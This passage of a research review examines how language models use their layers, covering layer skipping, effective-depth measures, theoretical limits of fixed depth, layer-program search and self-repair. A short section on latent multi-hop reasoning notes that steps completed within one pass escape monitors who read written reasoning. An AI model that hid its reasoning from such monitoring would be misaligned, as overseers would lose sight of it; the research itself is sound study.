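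The 14-billion-parameter models fit less well with the conclusion that models don't use more of their depth on harder problems. In the base version, which has 48 layers, the cosine measure moved from layer 27 on HellaSwag to layer 30 on both mathematics tasks, and the KL measure moved from layer 40 on HellaSwag to layer 42 on AIME24. The top-five overlap measure did not move. These shifts are small, and the three tasks differ in much more than difficulty, so they are weak evidence either way.

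The comparison between ordinary and reasoning models is more consistent. On AIME24, each model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions came within 0.03 of its base model on all three measures. Hu and colleagues infer that these models reason better because they write more steps, not because they compute more deeply at each token. This agrees with Nepal and colleagues' layer-skipping experiments, in which the layers critical for mathematics stayed the same after several kinds of training.

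They also report that larger models have about the same ratio as smaller ones. But the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers, so the comparison covers only three depths. In the base models, the cosine ratio on HellaSwag was 0.61 with 28 layers, 0.58 with 48 and 0.69 with 64.

### An effective depth below two

The choice of measure can matter even more than it does in these results. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the same term for a measure of how many clearly different states the stream passes through. They ran 10,000 passages of web text through sixteen open models and compared the stream at every pair of layers. Their formula is

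D = L / (1 + 2 · Σ (1 − k/L) · r(k))

where L is the number of layers, r(k) is the average similarity between layers that are k apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. If the layers had nothing in common, D would equal L. If they were all identical, D would be 1.

For residual streams, the formula can't give a value close to L, because each state contains everything that earlier layers added. In a two-layer model, if the second layer's contribution is as large as the first's and completely unrelated to it, the two states still share the first contribution. Their similarity is 0.5, so the formula gives 2 / (1 + 0.5), or about 1.33. With L layers whose contributions are all equally large and unrelated to each other, the result is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2.

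For 32 layers, this reference value is 1.94. Llama-3.1-8B's value was about 1.5, which is 24 percent lower. Gahtan and colleagues warn against dividing 1.5 by 32 and concluding that the model uses less than 5 percent of its depth, because the value is small mostly as a result of adding contributions together and would be small even if every layer did something different. They attribute the remaining gap largely to similarity between the layers' contributions, which doesn't prove that any layer is idle either. They used general text, so their results don't show whether models use more depth on harder problems.

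### Longer chains with one-word answers

Curth and colleagues designed their experiment to control difficulty more tightly. They generated short family stories in which each sentence gives one relationship. In a two-hop story, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model must complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". Other stories had up to ten hops, but the wording stayed simple. Each of the 14 possible answers was a single token, so the model had to answer in one forward pass.

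The study tested 29 pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters, on 100 stories of each length. In logit-lens predictions, family relationships became highly probable about two thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on short stories began to rise several layers earlier than accuracy on long ones. In most of the smaller models, the rise began at the same layer regardless of story length. Those models answered poorly, so their results may only show that they never carried out the longer computation.

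The right answer can be readable at an intermediate layer even when the model's output is wrong. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the lens gave the right answer to as many as half of the ten-hop stories at intermediate layers, but the final layer was right for only about 10 percent. The model often predicted a blank to fill in instead. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they gave it plain text rather than the chat format it was trained on.

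They also used activation patching to follow information from one token to another. They changed one relationship in a story, for example from brother to father, which changed the model's answer. They then copied the stream from the original run into the altered run, at one token and one layer, and calculated how much of the original answer came back:

recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

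Each term is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one in the named run. Negative results count as zero. Copying the changed word's stream works well in the early layers but stops working once the word's information has moved to other tokens. Copying the last token's stream works only once the information has arrived there. In the layers in between, the model is moving and combining information.

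In longer stories, information generally left the changed word at an earlier layer, both in the main set and in stories with more varied relationships. It also reached the last token earlier in the main set, but not in the more varied stories. So where these models used extra layers for longer chains, they seem to have mainly started sooner. A depth score could stay the same or even fall in that case, because it rises only when the balance shifts towards later layers.

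Curth and colleagues describe the evidence for pretrained models as limited. The patching results come from at most 30 stories for each combination of model and length. Those stories originally contained only brothers and sisters, and adding another sibling to a chain usually leaves the answer unchanged. A ten-hop story may therefore require far fewer than ten dependent steps.

### Easy and hard words

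Difficulty can also vary from word to word within an ordinary sentence. Gupta and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the token a model finally chose became its top prediction. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

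The model's default guesses may account for part of this gap. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens in the language. Most of these guesses changed later, but when the right word was "the", the default was already correct. So a word that appears early may be a lucky guess rather than the result of a short computation. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by also recording when the chosen token crossed a given rank for the last time, and they found that function words still came first.

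Word frequency has a harder time explaining why the first token of a multi-token factual answer emerges so late. In Pythia-6.9B, the first token of three-token answers became the top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Later tokens need less computation because the earlier ones are already in the context, as when "City" follows "New York". One-token answers became the top prediction around layer 15.

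They also found that the model answered multiple-choice questions in two stages. The permitted options rose to the top of the ranking in the first half of the layers, and the model chose between them later. To check this without the lens, they copied the stream from a question about whether a review was positive or negative into a question with the options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it at a later layer, it answered "positive" or "negative".

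Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use their depth flexibly, with easier predictions needing fewer layers. The evidence supports this for different kinds of tokens. It doesn't show whether a model uses more of its depth on a seven-step problem than on a three-step one, since even the solution to a hard mathematics problem contains many easy tokens.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define difficulty and depth in different ways.

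Difficulty levels in MATH reflect how hard people find the problems. A problem may be hard because it takes an unusual idea, even if the calculation that follows is short. Moving from HellaSwag to AIME24 changes the subject, style and length of the text at once. The family stories are a better test because they hold most of these constant and vary the number of relationships. However, sibling relationships make the number of hops an imperfect count of the steps required.

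When a model writes out its solution, a harder problem can lead to a longer text without any single token requiring deeper computation. Csordás and colleagues make a similar point about chain of thought, which lets a model store a partial result as text and start again from the first layer. A test with one-token answers prevents the model from spreading the work over a longer text.

Averaging over a written answer can also hide a real effect. Suppose ten of a solution's 200 tokens require real calculation, and these ten settle six layers later on hard problems. The average over all tokens then moves by only 0.3 layers. Curth and colleagues raise this objection to both earlier studies, but it applies more clearly to Hu and colleagues, because Csordás and colleagues used the largest effect across positions. Using the largest effect avoids dilution, but a single position that relies heavily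 on late layers can then set the value for an easy problem, leaving little room for a harder problem to raise it.

Skipping a layer shows whether the rest of the model depends on it, while reading the stream with a lens shows when an answer has become readable. The two kinds of evidence can disagree even within one model. After Curth and colleagues trained some models lightly on the family stories, the logit lens showed no difference in timing between short and long chains, but patching showed that the models used more layers to combine information in the long chains.

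The researchers also treated wrong answers differently. For facts, Gupta and colleagues counted only correct answers. Curth and colleagues included stories that the models got wrong, and neither Csordás and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues describe excluding failed problems. If a model cannot solve a contest problem and writes plausible text instead, we should not expect it to use extra depth. But keeping only the solved problems would probably select the ones that were easy for that model. The most informative comparison would report solved and failed problems separately.

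The pretrained models these researchers tested probably do not shift much towards later layers on harder problems. The evidence does not show that their use of depth is fixed, however. The best-controlled experiment found that the larger models adapted somewhat, partly through earlier layers, where the depth score would not count the change as deeper use.

### Can training change how a model uses its depth?

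Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic problems and found that these models did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. Some of these were standard transformers, so the standard architecture does not prevent a model from using its depth this way.

MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts universal transformer, reuses the same weights at different depths. A standard transformer that needs to look up two facts in a row must learn the lookup separately in an earlier layer and a later one. A model whose layers share weights can learn an operation once and use it again in later layers. In residual erasure tests on four examples, MoEUT used more of its layers than the standard transformer did, and its use of them depended more on the problem.

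Language models normally learn to predict all of their training text, including the questions. Csordás and colleagues also trained versions of both designs to predict only the answers. These versions used more of their layers on the answers, perhaps because they no longer needed capacity for predicting the questions, whose wording is hard to guess.

Deeper computation did not always mean better results, however. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, the two designs scored as follows:

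| Model | Learned to predict questions and answers (%) | Learned to predict answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41 | 48 |
| MoEUT | 36 | 63 |

MoEUT did much better than the standard transformer when it learned only the answers, but worse when it learned both the questions and the answers, even though it still used more of its depth. The models were all small, with about 244 million parameters, and the comparison of depth relied on inspecting individual examples. These results justify studying shared layers further but don't prove that they solve the problem.

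Training an existing model further had less effect. Csordás and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic. On individual problems, the model's use of depth changed for little more than the last one or two tokens before the answer, although the overall measurements suggested a marked increase. Restricting the training to answers made no difference this time.

Curth and colleagues got a stronger effect by training GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories. They compared LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices (here only to the attention parts), with adjusting all the weights. Both kinds of model learned to combine relationships as they appeared in the text, before reaching the question, and used more layers to do so in longer stories. The models with all their weights adjusted used much more of their depth for this, and in the larger ones, correct answers for harder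 stories emerged at later layers.

Unlike the models trained with LoRA, the fully trained models lost their general ability to produce language and did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, which were longer than any in training. Curth and colleagues suggest that a model that already uses its full depth on the training stories has no layers left for longer ones. They also suspect that the need to handle ordinary language limits how many layers a pretrained model can devote to one kind of reasoning.

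These two attempts may have had different results because Curth and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high as Csordás and colleagues did. But the models and tasks also differed, so this is only a guess.

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2026) examines models that start shallow and gain layers in the middle of the stack during training. It reports that they use their depth more effectively than models trained at full depth from the start. This again suggests that late layers contribute little partly because of how models are ordinarily trained.

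### Why deeper models can still be better

Adding layers seems to help even if models do not use the extra layers for longer chains of reasoning. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 open base models and found that deeper ones scored higher, and that this held after accounting for layer width.

They looked for an explanation by comparing Qwen2.5 1.5B with Qwen2.5 14B, which has 20 more layers. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's stream from the smaller model's. The predictions were most accurate for layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They infer that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

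The data don't fully support the inference, because a map can predict most of the stream well and still miss a small part that matters for a few difficult problems. The researchers also tested only one pair of models, and say that others should repeat the comparison with deeper ones.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) offers a compatible explanation. It finds that a language model's prediction error falls in inverse proportion to its depth, and suggests that many layers do similar work and their errors partly average out. If so, an extra layer would improve predictions the way an extra measurement improves an average, without necessarily letting the model take another step in an argument.

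### Which models the evidence covers

All of these studies used models with public weights. Csordás and colleagues ran some layer-skipping tests on Llama 3.1 405B, but their comparisons of easy and hard problems used models of up to 70 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion parameters, Curth and colleagues up to 14 billion, and Gupta and colleagues up to 8 billion. Curth and colleagues saw adaptive use of depth mainly in their larger models, so still larger models may not behave like the small ones.

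Most of the tasks were also single questions or short passages. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) applies layer skipping and effective-depth measures to complete runs of agents that plan, use tools and write code over many turns. It reports that depth use in these runs differs from depth use on static tasks, so results from short questions may not carry over to longer work.

None of the studies covers closed frontier models. Skipping a layer or reading the residual stream requires access to a model's internals, which the companies that run those models do not give the public.

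## How much could a model compute in one pass, whatever it does on easy prompts?

The experiments described so far measured how much of its depth a model used on particular problems. A model's reasoning capacity is the most reasoning it could do on any possible input, including inputs no one has tried. What it does on one prompt may be far below that maximum.

### Steps, layers and the maximum

Let k(x) be the number of dependent steps a model performs on input x, where each step needs the result of the one before. Counted in steps, the model's capacity is

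K = max over all x of k(x)

If a model names the capital of France in one step, it can perform at least one step in a pass, but it might be able to perform 2 or 20. Only prompts that require more steps can raise this lower bound, and only if the model solves them by performing those steps.

Researchers cannot observe k(x) directly either. Layer skipping and similar methods measure u(x), the number of layers that matter. Each layer applies attention and then an MLP, so u layers can carry out at most 2u of these operations in sequence. But a high u(x) does not imply many reasoning steps. For example, a model could move gradually from "France" to "Paris" over ten layers, with each layer making a tenth of the change. Skipping any of the ten would lower the probability of "Paris", so all ten would matter, even though the model performed only one reasoning step.

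### Following eight family links

Suppose that in a story, Ana's mother is Bea, Bea's mother is Cleo, and so on through Dora, Eva, Fay, Gina and Hana to Iris, making eight links. The question is who you reach by going back eight mothers from Ana.

One method is to follow the links one at a time, from Ana to Bea, then from Bea to Cleo, and so on. This takes eight rounds, and no round can start before the previous one has finished.

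Another method is to combine the links in pairs:

1. Ana leads to Cleo, Cleo to Eva, Eva to Gina, and Gina to Iris.
2. Ana leads to Eva, and Eva to Iris.
3. Ana leads to Iris.

After three rounds a single link remains, and the model only has to look up where it leads. A transformer is well suited to this method because it processes all positions in the text at once, so it can form the first round's four combinations in parallel.

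A model that follows a chain of k links one at a time needs k rounds, while one that repeatedly combines links in pairs needs about log2(k). With 32 rounds, the first could handle a chain of 32 links, and the second could in principle handle a chain of more than four billion.

If the story contains only one link and the question is who Ana's mother is, both methods need just one look-up, which takes one round. Two models with very different capacities could therefore give the same answer, use the same number of layers and still work after the same layers are removed.

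A longer chain can also mislead. On the eight-link question, the model that combines links in pairs needs fewer rounds than the other model, so it would seem to reason less deeply even though it could handle much longer chains. To tell the methods apart, an experimenter would have to lengthen the chain and see how the number of rounds grows.

A model may also be able to do more after further training than it does today, as with the models that Curth and colleagues trained on family stories.

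### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Each layer performs one round of attention over all the tokens in parallel, so a longer prompt allows more work per round but no more rounds. A 32-layer model performs 32 rounds whether the prompt has ten tokens or ten thousand. If the number of rounds a problem requires keeps growing with its length, the model must fail to solve it in one pass once the problem is long enough.

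Curth and colleagues cite theory that treats depth as a bottleneck for this reason. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than threshold circuits whose depth stays fixed as the input grows. These circuits are networks of simple gates that each check whether enough of their inputs are on. The proof assumes that the number of digits used for each value inside the model grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

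Complexity theorists widely believe that such circuits cannot solve certain step-by-step problems for inputs of every length, such as working out the final order of five objects after a long series of swaps. No one has proved this, and the corresponding limit on transformers depends on it. Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that transformers can solve such problems if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

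Clayton Sanford and colleagues studied a task close to the family example, in which a model must follow a chain of k pointers from token to token. They proved that a transformer can do this with a number of layers proportional to log(k), as the pairing method suggests. They also proved that it cannot do it with substantially fewer, if a standard conjecture about parallel computers holds and the model is narrow compared with the length of the text.

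Chain of thought loosens the limit, because a model that can follow only one link per pass could still answer the eight-link question by writing down each name as it goes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the gain depends on how many tokens the model may write. If that number grows in proportion to the input length, a suitable transformer can track the swaps. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a common definition of "efficiently solvable".

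These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't establish how many steps a particular 32-layer model can perform on a 200-word problem. The positive results show only that some setting of the weights would do the job. A mathematician may construct that setting by hand, and training on ordinary text may never produce it. The limits, however, hold for any weights that satisfy the assumptions.

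### Problems where later layers depend on earlier ones

Some problems gain nothing from depth, even when they involve a lot of information. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, analysed a simple case of in-context learning, in which a model works out a pattern from examples in its prompt. Each example pairs a vector x with a number y, where

y = θ · x + noise

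The hidden vector θ differs from prompt to prompt, and the model has to predict y for a new x. At each layer, the model can pool only d numbers from the examples, which act as measurements of θ, so a model with L layers can take d × L measurements. Raj and Reddy compared deep and shallow models while holding d × L fixed.

When θ comes from a Gaussian distribution, a measurement reduces the uncertainty by the same amount whatever its result. The best measurements are therefore known in advance, and one layer that takes all of them does as well as a deep model that spreads them across its layers.

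The second case uses a branching tree. Each branching point has its own coordinate, and θ combines only the coordinates on the path from the root to one leaf. A tree with five levels of branching has 31 branching points, but any one path passes through only five. A five-layer model can measure the root first, use the result to select a branch, and then measure the next point on that branch. A single layer limited to the same five measurements has to select them all before any results are available. Here the theory predicts that the deep model will do better.

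Raj and Reddy report that trained models matched these predictions. By replacing internal values at intermediate layers, they also confirmed that the information gathered so far determined what later layers collected. Their models use a simplified form of attention, so the results may not carry over directly to language models. But they illustrate why the choice of test matters. On the Gaussian task, a deep transformer should not outperform a shallow one, even if it could follow a branching path well.

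### Running the layers in a different order

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, looked for unused ability in existing models. They treated each layer as a function that the model could skip or repeat, and left the weights unchanged. A four-layer model normally runs its layers in the order 0, 1, 2, 3. An altered order might be 0, 2, 2, 3, which skips layer 1 and repeats layer 2.

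Li and colleagues tested four open models on mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. For each question, they searched for programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many edits and returns more often to those that have worked. The best programs they found raised accuracy by 21.0 to 62.7 percentage points. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 42.3 to 92.4 percent at the easiest level and from 8.6 to 44.2 percent at the hardest. For 34 percent of the questions that the models normally got wrong, a program shorter than the ordinary pass gave the right answer. They conclude that the ordinary pass captures "only a narrow subset of an LLM's latent reasoning capacity".

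However, the search used the correct answers to reward programs, giving 1 for a matching output and 0 otherwise, and it counted a question as solved if any program succeeded. Li and colleagues present the search as a diagnostic tool, not a practical way to run a model. The gains are an upper limit on what someone could achieve by choosing among those programs without knowing the answer.

Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated the experiment with six models and their own version of the search. They found gains of 31.4 to 68.4 points, which they explicitly describe as an upper bound. Their search made 200 tries per question. If each try independently had a 1 percent chance of being right, 87 percent of questions would have at least one success. Real programs are not independent, but the calculation shows that a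 search this large can succeed on most questions even if each program is rarely right.

Some of the reported patterns also follow from the scoring. When combining skipping and repeating, Westerhoff and colleagues counted a question as solved if any program solved it, including the ordinary pass, so the combined score can't be lower than the score for either alone. Likewise, allowing longer programs can't reduce the number of questions solved.

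The gains also do not fit the definition of capacity in a single pass. A program that repeats layers runs more operations in sequence than the ordinary model can. Its success may show that the weights are useful in a longer network, but not that the ordinary pass had unused capacity. Extra depth cannot explain the gains from programs that only skip layers, because a shorter stack cannot perform a longer chain of steps than the full one. Qwen3-32B solved 17.2 percent of the questions at the fourth level in its ordinary form, and 60.0 percent when the search could also choose programs that skip layers. The skipped layers may have been overriding an answer that was already present, or one of many altered versions of the model may have produced the right answer by chance.

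### How many of the successes were lucky?

The format of the answers accounts for part of the gains. Li and colleagues limited replies to 50 tokens and asked for the final answer in a box, showing the word ANSWER in the box as a placeholder. When Westerhoff and colleagues used the same instructions, Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder in 44 percent of its replies. Other models began explaining their reasoning and ran out of tokens before they reached the box. A program that makes the model answer immediately will correct such failures even if the model reasons no better.

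Westerhoff and colleagues added a trivial worked example to the prompt, which mostly fixed the problem, though not for Qwen3-32B. The largest gain in their study, 68.4 points, was for Qwen3-32B at the fourth level. The table compares that model's ordinary pass under two token limits with the search result, which used the shorter limit.

| Difficulty level | Ordinary pass, 50 tokens (%) | Ordinary pass, 1,024 tokens (%) | Any program found by the search, 50 tokens (%) |
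|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 97.1 |
| 2 | 51.6 | 68.0 | 96.3 |
| 3 | 38.2 | 68.6 | 91.3 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 70.6 | 85.7 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 37.0 | 58.4 |

The search scores cover 2,000 questions per level, while the other columns cover only 500 of those, so the comparison is approximate. At the fourth level, 59 percent of the ordinary answers had no box when the model could write only 50 tokens. Raising the limit brought accuracy to 70.6 percent, which recovers most of the apparent gain from search. The longer limit also lets the model reason in writing, so it both fixes the format and adds computation.

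The clearest test for lucky hits used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Westerhoff and colleagues took 6,866 questions that Qwen3-8B normally got wrong but answered correctly under some program. They then shuffled the options. The programs answered 94.2 percent of these questions correctly when rerun with the options in their original order, but only 17.7 percent after the shuffle. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time on most of the questions.

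Shuffling barely changed the ordinary model's overall accuracy, which stayed at about 42 percent, because some wrong answers became correct as some correct ones became wrong. The model kept 70 percent of its correct answers, far more than the programs did. Many of the programs had evidently made the model favour a particular letter. For instance, skipping layers 20 to 23 made it answer C on 76 percent of the questions.

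This control applies only to multiple-choice questions. A model cannot succeed on open mathematics questions by always choosing C, so each success is less likely to be a guess. Still, two findings suggest that many programs made only small corrections on these questions too. The search rescued 64 percent of the wrong answers that a language model judged close or related to the right one, compared with 41 percent of the unrelated ones. When a rescuing program contained several edits, undoing one of them broke the correction in 45 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model.

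Programs chosen in advance give a fairer idea of what the layers can do. Westerhoff and colleagues ranked programs by how many questions they solved, then tried them on new questions. For 71 percent of the new questions, at least one of the best 100 programs gave the right answer. The ordinary pass solved 28 percent, but it had one attempt at each question rather than 100. With five attempts, the best programs solved 43 percent, while five randomly sampled answers from the unmodified model reached 37 percent, so the programs improved on ordinary sampling by about six points.

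Li and colleagues trained a small network, called a router, to choose a program without seeing the answer, as practical use requires. It raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-3B from 51.1 to 54.6 percent on the easiest questions and from 26.1 to 26.9 percent on the hardest. When Westerhoff and colleagues trained a router on their own data with the improved prompt, it ranked the ordinary pass first for every question. With the original setup, they found gains only in two models whose answers had format problems, and a single fixed program raised accuracy more than the router did. But they could not explain all of Li and colleagues' results, particularly the higher scores for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which had no such format problem.

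### Answers without written steps

A more direct way to study capacity is to have the model answer a question that requires several dependent steps without writing any of them out. Researchers call this latent reasoning, and they often test it by making a model combine facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, includes a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could find the year and then the host country. It could also answer "United States" because it had often seen those words near her name, without considering the Olympics. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

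*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, which they could not have memorized in combination. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model might learn which city a fictional person lives in, then use its existing knowledge to name the country.

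The failure with two invented facts doesn't show that the models had too few layers, since the mixed questions also require two steps. The models may instead have stored the invented facts in a form or at a depth that made them hard to use in the second step. Real facts, which appear many times in different contexts during training, may be available in more places in the model.

These results matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its written reasoning, because the more steps a model can complete in one pass, the more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* cites this concern as its motivation.

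Ryan Greenblatt tested more capable models in Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop*. He built a new set of questions from facts that language models already know. One example is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. The models had to answer without any chain of thought:

| Model | Two facts in a row (%) | Three facts in a row (%) |
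|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31 | 7 |

Gemini 3 Pro's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models can look up only one fact per pass. If it found the answers by combining facts, it can do at least three dependent look-ups before writing anything. Its failures on the remaining questions don't contradict this, because capacity is the most a model can do. It may not have known a particular fact, or it may be able to chain only some kinds of facts. Opus 4's 7 percent is weaker evidence, since guesses and shortcuts could account for a larger share of such a small score.

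We cannot work out from the scores how many layers the look-ups took, because neither company has published the weights of these models. Scores also do not always rise with each release, since Opus 4 did better on this test than the later Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, so the scores show what those two could do, not the current limit.

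## Why can an answer survive the removal of a layer that helped to produce it?

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever component A or component B supplies a certain piece of information, and normally both do. Removing only A doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies the information. The same is true of removing only B.

| Components present | Answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | right |
| A only | right |
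| B only | right |
| neither | wrong |

An experimenter who removes one component at a time never tests the case in the last row, and will score both components as unimportant. Removing them together would reveal the dependence, but nobody can try every combination. A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers, 4,960 triples and more than four billion possible sets of layers.

Real models show a less tidy version of this, called self-repair, in which later components compensate for only part of the loss. Several teams have measured it, but they disagree about whether the later components change their behavior in response to the removal or were already counteracting the removed part's effect.

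### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right completion is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They scored the model by subtracting the other name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

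The model has 144 attention heads, and three of the later ones seemed to be mainly responsible for the answer. These heads, which the team called name movers, attend from the last token to the name that appears once and copy it. The team then removed all three at once by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that contained three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5 percent, far less than it should have if no other head could copy the name.

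The researchers searched the damaged model for heads that now promoted the right name directly and picked out eight, which they called backup name movers. These heads were already active in the intact model, but they didn't all behave the same way. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two favoured the wrong name.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards a model for working when parts are missing. They also found two heads, called negative name movers, that work against the name movers by lowering the logit of whichever name they attend to. These two heads matter in a later explanation of the same experiment.

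### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They compared two ways of measuring what a component does.

The direct effect of removing a component is the change in the answer's logit when every other component keeps the output it had in the ordinary run. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can calculate it by applying the model's output step to that component's contribution alone, with the final rescaling held fixed. The total effect is the change when all later components are free to react, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. Apart from any change in the final rescaling,

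total effect = direct effect + changes in what later components add

If a layer adds 4 units to the logit of the right answer, the direct effect of removing it is −4. If later layers then add 2.8 units more than before, the total effect is only −1.2.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". At the last token of each prompt, they replaced the attention output or the MLP output of one layer with its value on other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because a removal should also harm the later layers that rely on the missing output.

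In the examples they show, removing the attention output of one layer made a later attention layer promote the right answer more strongly. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it by less than before. These two responses were strongest when the removed layer was in the middle of the model, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

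The pattern differed in the earliest and last few layers. Removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, since early layers mostly prepare information for later ones. When one of the last few layers is removed, little of the network remains after it to compensate.

The model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would reward robustness as dropout does.

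They also give a toy model in which ablating a signal x has zero total effect under two very different mechanisms. One component supplies x, a later component adds f, and the output is x + f. In the first mechanism, which they call erasure, f always equals −x. The output is zero whether or not x is present, so x never influences it. In the second, f is zero while x is present and supplies the missing signal when x is removed. The output is again the same with or without x, but in an ordinary run x produces all of it.

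### Repair without a backup

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole attention layers to single heads, and from one kind of prompt to ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing it lowers that logit by 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

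Self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, mostly when attention heads in later layers were removed. It was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Part of it came from the rescaling step before the output, which no one had thought of as a repair mechanism. The model divides the final vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. A head that promotes the right token often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the vector. S then falls to a smaller value S′, and the division enlarges everything that remains. For a head whose output no later component reads,

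change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 to that total, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The drop is less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component changed its output.

This rescaling offset about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, measured on the tokens where that effect was largest. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as rough because the percentages for individual tokens were often extreme. The rescaling tends to be largest under zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, this could even raise the logit of the correct token.

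Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, which reads that head's output, adds −0.7x, so that together they contribute 0.3x. Removing the head also removes the neuron's −0.7x, so the total loss is only 0.3x. By the definition above, this counts as 0.7x of self-repair, but it happens because the neuron stops cancelling part of the head's output, not because it takes over the head's function. They call this anti-erasure.

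A few neurons often accounted for much of this response. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. But the neurons involved varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 percent of the tokens where repair was greatest. Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

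They also discuss how real backups could arise. Several heads in different layers may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first to do it would also add a signal that the job is done, and later heads that detect the signal would not repeat it. If an experimenter removes the first head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. They tested part of this idea by feeding a head's own output back into its input. In some heads this made the output weaker, which is consistent with the head detecting such a signal. But other heads' output grew stronger, and some basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, did not seem to have backups at all.

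### Finding backups by removing the heads they replace

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant component there. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, therefore measure each head twice. They remove it once from the intact model and once from a model that has already lost a chosen set of primary heads. Its score is the growth in its effect:

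score = effect of removing the head after the primary heads − effect of removing it from the intact model

An effect here is the size of the shift in the model's whole output distribution, so measuring it doesn't require the right answer. Even an important head scores about zero if it matters equally in both models.

In a test on GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as the primary set and ranked the other 141 heads, eight of which were the documented backups. They report the result as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

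| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing one head at a time from the intact model | 0.60 |
| Best other score measured in the intact model | 0.67 |
| Best score measured only after removing the name movers | 0.77 |
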